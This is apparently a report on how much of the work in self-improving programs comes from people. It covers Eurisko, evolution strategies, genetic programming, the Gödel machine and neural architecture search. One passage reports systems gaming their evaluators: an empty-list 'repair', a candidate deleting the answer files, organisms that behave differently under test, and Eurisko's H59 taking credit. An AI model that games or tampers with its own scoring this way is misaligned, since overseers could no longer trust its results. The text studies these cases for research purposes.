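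The figure is Lenat's estimate, with no calculation behind it. It comes from this passage in his paper, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* received in August 1982 and published the next year. Johnson's article repeated it in 1984. Because the figure comes right after Lenat's account of the morning checks, it seems to reflect mainly his steering of the program. He does not say whether he also counted the 146 concepts or the starting fleet. Counting them would probably reduce the program's share to less than 40 percent.

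Lenat credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs and with recognising the significance of most of them. He recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time, so he and the program shared the work of evaluation. For instance, Eurisko came up with fighters that could fly themselves into battle and then drop the extra equipment, so they needed no carrier. Lenat says it found this design more or less by accident and did not recognise how good it was.

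Lenat also wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. An obvious test would have been to run the program without the morning checks. The closest thing to such a test comes from Eurisko's simulations of biological evolution. Lenat reports, without giving figures, that they made almost no progress with random mutation, the usual starting point for evolved programs, but progressed rapidly when heuristics guided the mutations.

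### Why AM worked

In August 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a critique of AM, followed by a defence of it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always saying clearly what theory they embodied. They used AM as their example, saying that its performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure", which made it a poor foundation for other people's work.

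In its defence of the programs, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a journal version of a conference paper by Lenat and Brown (1983), shifted much of the credit from AM's heuristics to the way AM represented its concepts. AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program, and Lisp has mathematical roots. The definition of a "set of sets", for example, takes two lines, which check that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave AM a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. In effect, AM was searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happened to mean something in mathematics. Heuristics were not related to Lisp in this way, so the same small changes to them produced nonsense until Lenat designed a language of slots for them.

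The choice of Lisp as AM's language was a large human contribution that a list of AM's rules would not show. Much of that contribution was the work of John McCarthy, who designed Lisp in the 1950s. A good representation puts useful ideas a few small changes apart, so even a crude search will find some of them. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". He also attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that allows repeats, which is the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

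Kenneth Haase, who was rebuilding Eurisko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the name Cyrano, thought this explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting point and divisors-of was only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase gave at least as much credit to AM's use of each discovery as vocabulary for the next. He was less impressed by CANONIZE, the operation that had produced numbers. Producing numbers was AM's most important step, but CANONIZE was one of its least general tools. It recognised only a handful of relationships between lists and was useless once AM had moved on to numbers.

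In 1986 Cyrano was still unfinished, but it too could start with sets and arrive at numbers. Eurisko relied on heuristics to keep its methods suited to its growing stock of concepts, whereas Haase designed Cyrano to always describe new concepts in terms its existing methods could work on. He still expected that a program would eventually need to revise its own heuristics, but he had taken over part of a job that Lenat wanted the program to do itself.

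Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that after more than ten years, nobody understood why AM had worked. Lenat and his co-authors had by then blamed its limits on a lack of new heuristics, on its representation and on a lack of general knowledge about the world, but nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. Dietterich suspected that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much, because AM's operations for creating concepts would produce plenty of interesting mathematics anyway. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had applied a set of such operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, division, square roots, logarithms and more, without altering the internal code of the starting concepts.

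Shen's result is good evidence that much of AM's arithmetic did not need AM's heuristics. It doesn't show that the heuristics were useless, because they also helped identify the primes as worth attention, and Shen chose the operations knowing what AM had found. In all these explanations, AM's success depended on something a person supplied, whether the heuristics, the language, the method of forming concepts or the operations.

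Better tests are now possible because the source code for both programs is public. Lenat died in August 2023, and that November *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, described finding the code in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis, which listed the four files needed to copy AM. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, has since provided a copy of Eurisko with instructions for running it on a modern computer. Researchers could switch off the heuristics Eurisko created, or replace them with random changes, and compare the results. The morning checks of 1981 will be harder to reconstruct because they depended on what Lenat happened to understand and like.

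## Evolutionary computation: self-adapting search and evolved programs

Lenat reported that his simulations of evolution made almost no progress with random mutation until heuristics guided it. Researchers in evolutionary computation left the changes random and relied on selection to keep the useful ones. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies, scores them with a fitness function (its evaluator), and builds the next generation from those that score well. The candidates can be lists of numbers, circuits, robot bodies or whole programs.

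Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, quotes a 1950 passage in which Turing compares changes to a machine with mutations, and natural selection with the "judgment of the experimenter". In most evolutionary algorithms the computer now does the judging, but a person still chooses the criteria beforehand.

### Step sizes that evolve

In 1964 students at the Technical University of Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, were looking for the best shape for a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes their whole method as two rules. The students changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. They kept the new version if it was no worse than the old one, and otherwise went back. This procedure beat two standard methods from numerical mathematics.

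It is hard to choose how large the random changes should be. Very small changes are improvements about half the time, but they make little progress, and very large ones are almost never improvements. Rechenberg calculated that the best success rate was about 27 percent for one simplified problem and 18 percent for another, and he settled on a fifth. Under this "1/5th rule", the program tracks how many changes succeed, then makes them larger if more than a fifth do and smaller if fewer do. The rule adjusts the search, but a person wrote the rule and it stays fixed throughout.

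Self-adaptation makes the step size itself evolve. Each candidate carries its own step size σ (sigma) along with the n numbers y₁ to yₙ that the search is trying to improve. A child inherits both and alters the step size first:

σ′ = σ · exp(τz₀)

yᵢ′ = yᵢ + σ′zᵢ

Each z is a new random draw from the standard bell curve, so it usually falls between −2 and 2. The factor exp(τz₀) is always positive and is as likely to double the step size as to halve it. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the factor is log-normal. The constant τ (tau) sets how quickly step sizes can change, and Beyer and Schwefel suggest 1/√n as a first guess.

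Suppose the task is to make y₁² + y₂² as small as possible, so that the best answer is (0, 0). With two numbers, τ is about 0.71. The parent is at (3, 4), which scores 25, and has a step size of 1. It produces five children:

| Child | Draw z₀ | New step size | Draws z₁, z₂ | New position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.03 | −0.9, −0.6 | (1.17, 2.78) | 9.1 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.49 | −0.8, −1.0 | (2.61, 3.51) | 19.1 |
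| C | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.1, −0.2 | (4.57, 3.72) | 34.7 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3, −0.9 | (3.23, 3.32) | 21.4 |
| E | 1.6 | 3.10 | 0.5, 0.7 | (4.55, 6.17) | 58.8 |

Child A has the lowest score, so it becomes the next parent and passes on its step size. The search now takes steps about twice as long, which is sensible this far from the target. The program never scored the step size directly. Luck also played a part, since child E had an even larger step size and landed much further from the target. But over many generations, step sizes that suit the current position tend to produce better children and so survive. As *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) puts it, selection adapts the step size "for free".

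In the notation of the first section, a small part of the improver I has moved into the target X. The designer still chooses the numbers of parents and children, τ, the starting point, the formula for altering step sizes, when to stop, and whether a parent may survive when all its children are worse. Schwefel's preferred version always discards the parent. Critics in the 1970s thought this absurd, but it can help correct steps that are far too long. Every child is then worse than its parent, and selecting the least bad child favours shorter steps.

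These choices can decide whether self-adaptation works at all. In *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, Omeradzic and Beyer studied it on a standard test problem with many misleading low points. The log-normal factor has a slight bias, which on this problem could stop the step size from adapting, so that the search never reached the answer. They proposed a different random distribution, so people were still repairing the adaptation rule after decades of self-adapting step sizes.

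### Breeding programs

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, applied the same approach to programs and called it genetic programming. It represents each program as a tree, with operations such as "+" at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. A run has four steps:

1. Create a population of random programs from a given stock of operations and inputs.
2. Run each program and score it.
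3. Pick programs at random, favouring those that score well. Copy some unchanged, mutate some by replacing a branch with a new random one, and cross others by swapping branches between two parents.
4. Repeat with the new population until a program is good enough or time runs out.

*Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) gives a small example in which the goal is a program that computes x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. A program's error is the area between its curve and the correct one.

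| First generation | Error | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.67 | Copied, and crossed with x² + 1 |
| x² + 1 | 1.00 | Crossed with x + 1 |
| 2 | 1.70 | Mutated into 1 |
| x | 2.67 | Leaves no offspring |

The tree for x² + 1 is (x · x) + 1. The crossover replaces its first x with the entire other parent, x + 1, which gives ((x + 1) · x) + 1. This equals x² + x + 1, so the second generation already contains the answer.

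Real runs take longer. In another of Koza's examples, 500 programs evolved towards x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, and a correct one appeared in generation 34. The available inputs did not include the number 1, so the program produced it with cos(x − x). Koza comments that a human programmer would not have done it that way.

Before a run can start, a person has to complete what Koza calls the five preparatory steps:

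- choose the terminals, which are the inputs and constants;
- choose the functions, such as arithmetic or "if";
- write the fitness measure;
- set the population size, the number of generations and other settings;
- decide when to stop and how to pick the result.

The terminals and functions define the search space, and the fitness measure is the evaluator. Koza also designed the general method, including the crossover and the rule for picking parents. The run can still contribute a great deal, because it produces the program itself, including its size and shape. There may be very little human guidance during a run, but that is because people have already done the five steps. It is therefore odd that Popular Science (2006) described genetic programming as solving complex engineering problems "with virtually no human guidance".

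### The AI ratio

Koza counted a result as a success if it was "human-competitive", meaning that it met at least one of eight criteria. For example, it could match a patented invention, be publishable as new science, improve on a series of human solutions to an old problem, or compete on equal terms in a contest against people or human-written programs. *Definition of “Human-Competitive”* explains that a result must earn the label without credit for having been produced by a machine.

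By 2010 Koza had counted 76 such results, including quantum algorithms and a set of rules for tuning industrial controllers that received a US patent in 2005. The standard is not always high, since the list also includes a robot soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written entries. More importantly, all eight criteria concern only the result, so a team could meet them by working out nearly the whole answer and leaving one number for the computer to find.

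The AI ratio, short for "artificial-to-intelligence", was meant to fill this gap. It compares what the automatic method delivers (the A) with the intelligence that people supply in applying it to a particular problem (the I), so a method that delivers a lot with little human help has a high ratio. The term was in use by 2000, when the keywords of Koza (2000), *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, included "high A/I ratio".

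One of the 76 results, from 1996, shows how hard this is to measure. Koza and three colleagues evolved an electrical filter and arrived at a ladder-shaped circuit that George Campbell had patented in 1917. A low-pass filter of this kind lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. For the low-pass version, people supplied:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting circuit | A voltage source, fixed resistors and some wires that the run could modify |
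| Building blocks | Inductors and capacitors, with operations for connecting them in series, in parallel and so on |
| Simulator | SPICE, a large program that engineers use to predict how a circuit will behave |
| Fitness measure | Deviation from the desired voltage at 101 frequencies, with ten times the weight for unacceptable deviations |

The search found the ladder, the number of components and their values without anyone specifying them or guiding it towards them. That was a real achievement, but people chose components that they knew could make a good filter, and the SPICE simulator contains decades of knowledge about circuits.

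Koza's definition counts only what people supply for the particular problem, so the I, the human contribution, is small when the next filter needs little more than a new set of target voltages. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* similarly notes that one set of functions can serve for many different circuits. But this means that the second filter gets a much higher ratio than the first, even if the two runs are equally difficult, because the setup was already done for the first. If we also count the work that went into SPICE, the ratio falls sharply for both.

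The ratio also has no unit for either half. An hour of an expert's time is worth more than an hour of a beginner's, and nobody knows how to weigh a filter against a quantum algorithm. Koza could therefore call a ratio high or low, but had no way of calculating it. *The Turing Ratio* (2003) proposed a related measure that compares computational benefit with investment, including programmer time and hardware. These inputs can at least be counted, but hours of work are a poor measure of how much of the answer people supplied. We would learn more from an ablation, such as repeating the filter run with a cruder simulator or a less helpful set of components.

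### Evolving the operators

Ordinary genetic programming keeps its variation operators, mutation and crossover, fixed. A natural next step is to evolve them too. Beyer and Schwefel describe a modest version, in which an outer evolution strategy runs several inner ones in parallel, isolated from each other for a while, and then breeds from those that did best. This can find good step sizes where ordinary self-adaptation has trouble, because it rewards progress over a longer period. But people still set the outer strategy's population size and rules.

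*Learning to Evolve* (2019) instead uses a neural network to control the search. In one version the network outputs the factor that changes each candidate's step size, and in another it selects the parents. This replaces a handwritten rule with a learned one, but people still design the network and its training.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich had gone further, proposing that genetic programming could also breed the programs that do the breeding, that another level could breed those, and so on. It is an early concrete design for recursive self-improvement, though on the computers of the time it was mostly a proposal.

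In Lee Spector's "autoconstructive evolution", which dates from the early 2000s, each program has to solve the problem and also contains the code that produces its own children. The ways of reproducing therefore evolve along with the solutions, rather than on a separate level. Spector had designed a programming language, Push, in which programs can easily handle other programs as data. A program can reproduce very reliably by copying itself exactly, but then nothing evolves, so people had to add rules that require children to differ from their parents.

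For about fifteen years these systems were interesting to watch but not very useful. In 2016, Spector and colleagues acknowledged that earlier versions had not solved hard problems, and presented a new one that could solve at least some, including a benchmark task in writing software. That was progress, but far from showing that evolved operators generally beat handwritten ones. The new version also succeeded partly because of human improvements, such as a better way of selecting parents. More recent systems mostly let a language model propose the changes instead.

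### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that seems to limit all such attempts. Take a finite set of points X, a finite set of possible scores Y, and every function f that assigns a score to each point. Then for any two search algorithms a and b that never try the same point twice, any number of tries m, and any sequence of scores d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

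where both sums run over all the functions f. In words, if every function counts equally, all algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. So none is better than any other on average, whatever the measure of success.

For example, if a search covers three points that can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Whichever point the search tries first, it finds a 1 in four of them. Whichever it tries second, it has found a 1 in six of the eight by then. Choosing the second point cleverly doesn't help, because across all eight functions the first score carries no information about the others. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory* (2013) states the general lesson that, without prior knowledge of the function, the scores already seen give no clue about the rest.

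The theorem also covers algorithms that adapt or rewrite themselves. However often a program edits its own search rule, it still chooses the next point from earlier scores. Self-modification therefore can't produce an advantage over all possible problems. Any advantage on a particular set of problems depends on how well the search matches that set.

But the theorem doesn't imply that people must supply the match between algorithm and problem, or that the match has to be detailed. Nearly all the functions it averages over are patternless noise, which nobody wants to optimise. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that the result need not hold for a subset of problems, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that for functions of real numbers it holds only in a few extreme cases. Evolution strategies rely mainly on the assumption that small changes usually have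 small effects. This assumption comes from people, but it is weak enough to suit a huge range of engineering problems. Wolpert and Macready later showed that the theorem fails for some kinds of self-play, where a program has to produce a champion to face an opponent.

"No free lunch" is a good argument against the claim that a search needs no assumptions, but a bad argument for the view that the people who wrote the search did most of the work.

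### Results that surprised the designers

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand stories of evolved results that the researchers running the experiments had not expected. They chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such results occur. The stories do show that researchers can write the search space and the evaluator without knowing what they will produce.

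One team evolved ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, so that a real one could cope with damage. The program looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit shows even more clearly that not everything in the result came from people. Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations a circuit did this perfectly. It worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on quirks of that chip. When Thompson switched off parts not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts affected it through electromagnetic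 coupling. No one had listed that effect as a building block. It was available because Thompson tested the candidates on a physical chip, whereas Koza's filter could use only what was in the simulator.

Many of the other surprises came from loopholes in the scoring. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and the evolved "repair" always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave the whole population full marks. Like Eurisko's H59, which added its own name to other rules' discoveries, this candidate could interfere with the system that scored it.

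When evolved solutions score well through a loophole, people have to intervene again. GenProg's users changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour until the repairs were real. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move across the ground, he first got tall, rigid ones that fell over, because falling is fast. He had to let each creature settle before the program measured its speed.

Charles Ofria had similar trouble with digital organisms that compete to copy themselves and have no explicit fitness function. He wanted to stop them from copying faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Making the inputs random was not enough either, so Ofria finally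 had the program track each line of descent and remove any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These corrections are human steering, even though they end up in the code and look like design. They also don't always work. William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

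## The Gödel machine: a design in which every line of code may be rewritten

Samuel's checkers program could not change its piece-advantage term, and Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko from the rest of the program. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine with no protected software. It may rewrite any of its code, including the code that decides on rewrites, as soon as it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Zhang and colleagues call the design the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

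Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, although Bas Steunebrink of Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA worked on one for several years. So there are no results to compare with AlphaZero's. The design is still useful as an extreme case because it shows what people would have to supply even if a program could edit everything.

### How a rewrite happens

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole machine, itself included. The machine's goal is a utility function, which in the standard version is the total reward it can expect for the rest of its life:

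u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step of its life. E stands for the expected value, since the machine usually can't be sure how the environment will respond. A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can write down a candidate rewrite, named switchprog, and build a proof about it line by line.
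2. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom (a starting assumption), applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed in its own memory. This keeps invalid steps out of the proof.
3. The machine checks whether the last line has the form "u if switchprog takes over at time t > u if the present program continues at time t".
4. If it does, and there is still time before t, the machine hands control to switchprog at that moment. Switchprog may then overwrite the solver, the searcher and all the other software. If not, the search goes on.

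In the notation of the first section, the improver I is now part of the target X. The searcher can edit itself, so no outer rule has to edit it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is better than waiting for any other rewrite the searcher might find later. This is because the present program would keep searching if left alone, so the value of leaving it alone already includes every better rewrite it would find.

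Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Its searcher needs another 10 hours to find a rewrite that will raise the rate to 20 points an hour.

| Choice now | Points over 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Keep the present program | 10 × 10 + 90 × 20 = 1,900 |
| Rewrite A: 12 points an hour, but deletes the searcher | 100 × 12 = 1,200 |
| Rewrite B: 12 points an hour, and keeps the searcher | 10 × 12 + 90 × 20 = 1,920 |

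A greedy program would accept A, because 12 is more than 10. A Gödel machine would not, but it would accept B if it could prove these figures.

The theorem holds only if people can write the goal as a formula and the axioms do not contradict each other. A machine can prove anything from a contradiction, including that a ruinous rewrite is useful. The axioms must also be true for the rewrite to help in the real world. If a robot's axioms put its battery life at ten hours when it is really six, the robot could correctly derive that it should make a change that leaves it stranded.

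The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. It holds even for a Gödel machine that never finds a proof and never changes its first program. "Optimal" is also relative to the searcher the machine has at the time, so a different first searcher might have led to a better result.

### What people write before the run

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hardware axioms | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
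| Reward axioms | Which inputs count as reward, and what each action costs |
| Environment axioms | What people know or assume about how the world responds |
| Mathematical axioms and rules of logic | Arithmetic, probability and the permitted steps in a proof |
| Initial-state axioms | What the memory contains at the start, including the program itself |
| Utility axioms | The goal |
| First solver | For example, an existing learning program |
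| First proof searcher | Includes a choice of which proof techniques get the most time |

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A person has to decide what those bits mean and why they are worth 3.

The environment axioms are the hardest to write. Unlike the spam filter in the first section, a Gödel machine could change its scoring formula when spam started to arrive as pictures. But it would first have to prove that the change would improve its results, which would require axioms about the mail it will receive.

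Schmidhuber answers that these axioms can be probabilistic and very general. For example, they might assume only that the environment follows some computable rule, and that rules which take a long time to compute are less likely. He adds that the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out such a machine. That is correct, but only because someone has assumed that some environments are more likely than others.

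### Rewriting the searcher and the goal

The proof searcher is an obvious thing to improve. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of its subroutines. The change is quick to make and the benefit lasts as long as the machine runs, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile. The proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either one. The machine might even delete the searcher, for example if all its reward comes from pressing a lever as fast as possible and further searching would only waste time.

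The same rule covers the axioms and the goal. The machine may add theorems it has derived to its axioms, to shorten later proofs. It may also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. For example, it could not switch to a function that awards a million points for doing nothing, because doing nothing earns very little under the current function, so the required proof doesn't exist.

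Requiring a proof solves the kind of cheating Lenat found in Eurisko. Lenat put the scoring code out of reach, while Schmidhuber demands a proof before the code can be changed. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) kept this safeguard in the revised formula in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, which always takes the utility function from the machine judging a rewrite, not from the rewritten version. Otherwise, they point out, the machine could change its goal arbitrarily.

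After a rewrite, the machine bases its next proof on its current axioms and goal, even if the rewrite changed them. But any new goal had to pass a test based on the previous goal, and people supplied the first goal.

### Why nobody has built a complete one

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some good rewrites, however much computing power it has. He replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either".

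This reply is too hasty, because engineers often adopt useful changes without proof. When trial games went badly, Samuel rightly limited how often his program swapped features. A Gödel machine can also use trials, since it can record what it observes and reason about probabilities. But it would still have to prove that, given the trial results, the change is worthwhile over its remaining lifetime.

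Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. The first searcher gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of its time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If that technique needs a thousand steps to produce its proof, a computer that performs a billion steps per second could take about three million years to find the proof. Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal only in its "order of complexity", which ignores constant factors, even one of 10²⁰. He hoped that the machine would soon prove that some change would speed up its searcher, but it has to find that proof with the first searcher.

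People could start with a much better theorem prover, which would help with the search but would not supply missing axioms. The Future of Life Institute quotes Steunebrink on this problem: "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". A proof based on a description of the lab may not apply elsewhere.

If the machine replaces its searcher, it must also show that the new searcher's later rewrites will be good. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this harder, because it implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore cannot simply argue that the new searcher will act only on what it has proved, and so will be right. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, reports that Steunebrink saw this as a possible obstacle to the implementation. Schmidhuber is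 right that a valid proof would cover all the later self-changes that follow from a rewrite, but Löb's theorem blocks the easiest way of getting one.

### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

In 2011 Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation, and described their own as ongoing. They had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run code that can inspect and modify itself. They also revised the design to make it easier to program. The original formula adds up rewards over all future time steps, which is awkward to calculate. Their version uses an explicit list of what the program will do next. The machine compares two such lists, "wait until time t, then run switchprog" and "carry on as usual". To do this, it can copy its own state and try both lists on the copy until it has an answer or runs out of time.

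They argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. The searcher might use half the processing time, but a computer twice as fast would make up for that.

By 2013 Steunebrink had a working system called Sleight, in which a running program could stop to examine itself at any of about 50 million points per second. A program could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine it ran on. Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. Sleight could edit code, but it had no way yet to decide which edits to make. Steunebrink was still working on the hardware axioms, which describe, inside the system, how its own instructions behave. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle code that was running at the time and included the prover itself.

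Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, switch it on and wait. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, spending time with them, testing them now and then and correcting them. In this report's terms, he expected a lot of human steering. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) objects that research on provable self-improvement focuses on whether a given change is provably good and neglects the more important question of how a system comes up with good changes. Steunebrink's alternative was to let a system make very small, reversible changes without first proving anything about them.

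Other researchers have used Gödel's name for systems that don't require proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change when there is enough statistical evidence for it, and limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. Stricter limits let fewer bad changes through, but they also reject more good ones or require more testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, tests its changes on benchmarks. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's own group built learners that undid any self-modification not followed by faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier method ran on the computers of the time.

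### The goal and the starting assumptions

Schmidhuber wanted to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort in the most general way possible". In theory, his design goes a long way towards this. Nobody has to approve a rewrite or repair the searcher, and after enough rewrites there might be no human-written code left. The machine's share would then be much larger than the 40 percent that Lenat credited to Eurisko.

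But the human part that remains would be unusually important, because nobody would be there to correct it. If the programmer of a mail filter got the penalties wrong, a Gödel machine with that goal could rewrite every line of its code, prove that each rewrite was an improvement, and get steadily better at the wrong task. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program.

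People also choose the axioms, and a practical machine would probably need more of them. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which useful theorems people should add to the starting axioms so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch.

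## Automated search for neural network architectures and learning algorithms

AlphaZero taught itself chess, but people designed its neural network and learning rule. Since 2016, researchers have made a serious effort to automate both jobs. Their programs train each candidate design, measure how well it performs, and use the result to choose the next one, rather than proving that a change is worth making, as a Gödel machine does.

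### A network that designs networks

An architecture is the layout of a network: how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method works like this:

1. The controller writes a design as a string of choices. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers that feed into it.
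2. A program builds this network and trains it.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 images held back from training. Its accuracy, cubed, is the reward R.
4. The controller adjusts its own numbers, θ, to make the choices behind good rewards more likely.

For a batch of m networks, step 4 moves θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, …, a₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

P is the probability that the controller gave to choice aₜ after its earlier choices, and ∇ log P is the direction of change in the controller's parameters that raises P. The baseline b is a running average of past scores. If b is 0.70, a network that scores 0.75 makes the controller slightly more likely to repeat each choice in that design, and a network that scores 0.65 makes it less likely.

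In the first section's notation, the controller is part of the improver I. It gets better during the run, but its own layout and training rule stay fixed, even though one of its tasks is to design networks of the same general type as itself.

The controller tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The results depended a good deal on what people did around it:

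| Set-up | Test error |
|---|---|
| Controller chooses filters and connections | 5.50% |
| Controller also chooses how far the filters move at each step | 6.01% |
| People add two pooling layers (which shrink the image), group the layers into blocks of three and offer smaller numbers of filters | 4.47% |
| People add 40 filters to every layer of that network | 3.65% |

Zoph and Le compared their final error of 3.65 percent with 3.74 percent for a similar network designed by hand, although another hand-designed version reached 3.46 percent. They reduced the error from 4.47 to 3.65 percent entirely by hand, by enlarging the network from 7.1 million adjustable numbers to 37.4 million. The controller's connections worked well, but the crude alternative of connecting every layer to every other one worked almost as well, with an error of 5.56 percent instead of 5.50. Removing all the connections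 that skip a layer raised the error to 7.97 percent.

A control experiment on a second task, predicting the next word in a text, replaced the controller with random choices from the same menu. The controller's designs were better, both on average and when comparing the best from each method, so its search contributed something on this task.

### Cells, and what random choice can do with them

Later researchers made the search need much less computation by giving it less to design. The 2017 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a follow-up by Zoph and colleagues that found a building block, called a cell, on a small dataset and reused it on a large one. The program designs the cell, and people usually decide how to stack copies of it into a network.

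DARTS, a widely used method from 2018, leaves little of the network's design open to search. Its image cell has four nodes. Each node takes two inputs from earlier in the cell and applies an operation to each, chosen from a short list of convolutions and pooling operations that experts already used. The finished network is a stack of 20 cells. DARTS also saves time by training one shared set of weights for all the candidate designs, and its search took about five days of graphics processor time, compared with 2,000 or more for some earlier methods.

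Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random designs from this space in two ways. In the first, they trained hundreds of designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and so on. In the second, they used shared weights, as DARTS does, but randomly picked which designs to train and compare. The text scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the next word. Lower is better in both columns.

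| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

DARTS kept a small lead over random search on images but lost it on text. The text result was partly luck, since a second run of the random method scored 56.5, which is worse because lower scores are better. A network designed by people scored 54.4, better than any of these. The earlier random baseline looked weak mainly because it had tried only 24 designs for images and eight for text, while Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping version tried over 700 and over 300, respectively.

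Random search uses no knowledge of neural networks to choose designs, so their accuracy must come from elsewhere, mostly from the operations, the stacking and the training recipe that people supplied. Some of it also comes from selection, because random search picks the best of many candidates. A cleverer method's contribution is the accuracy it gains over random search. Comparing the two is the same ablation as replacing the coin in the spam filter with another proposer.

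Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed selection as well. They took eight search methods and five sets of images. For each combination they trained eight designs that the method had found and eight picked at random from the same space, using the same recipe, and calculated

RI = 100 × (Accₘ − Accᵣ) / Accᵣ

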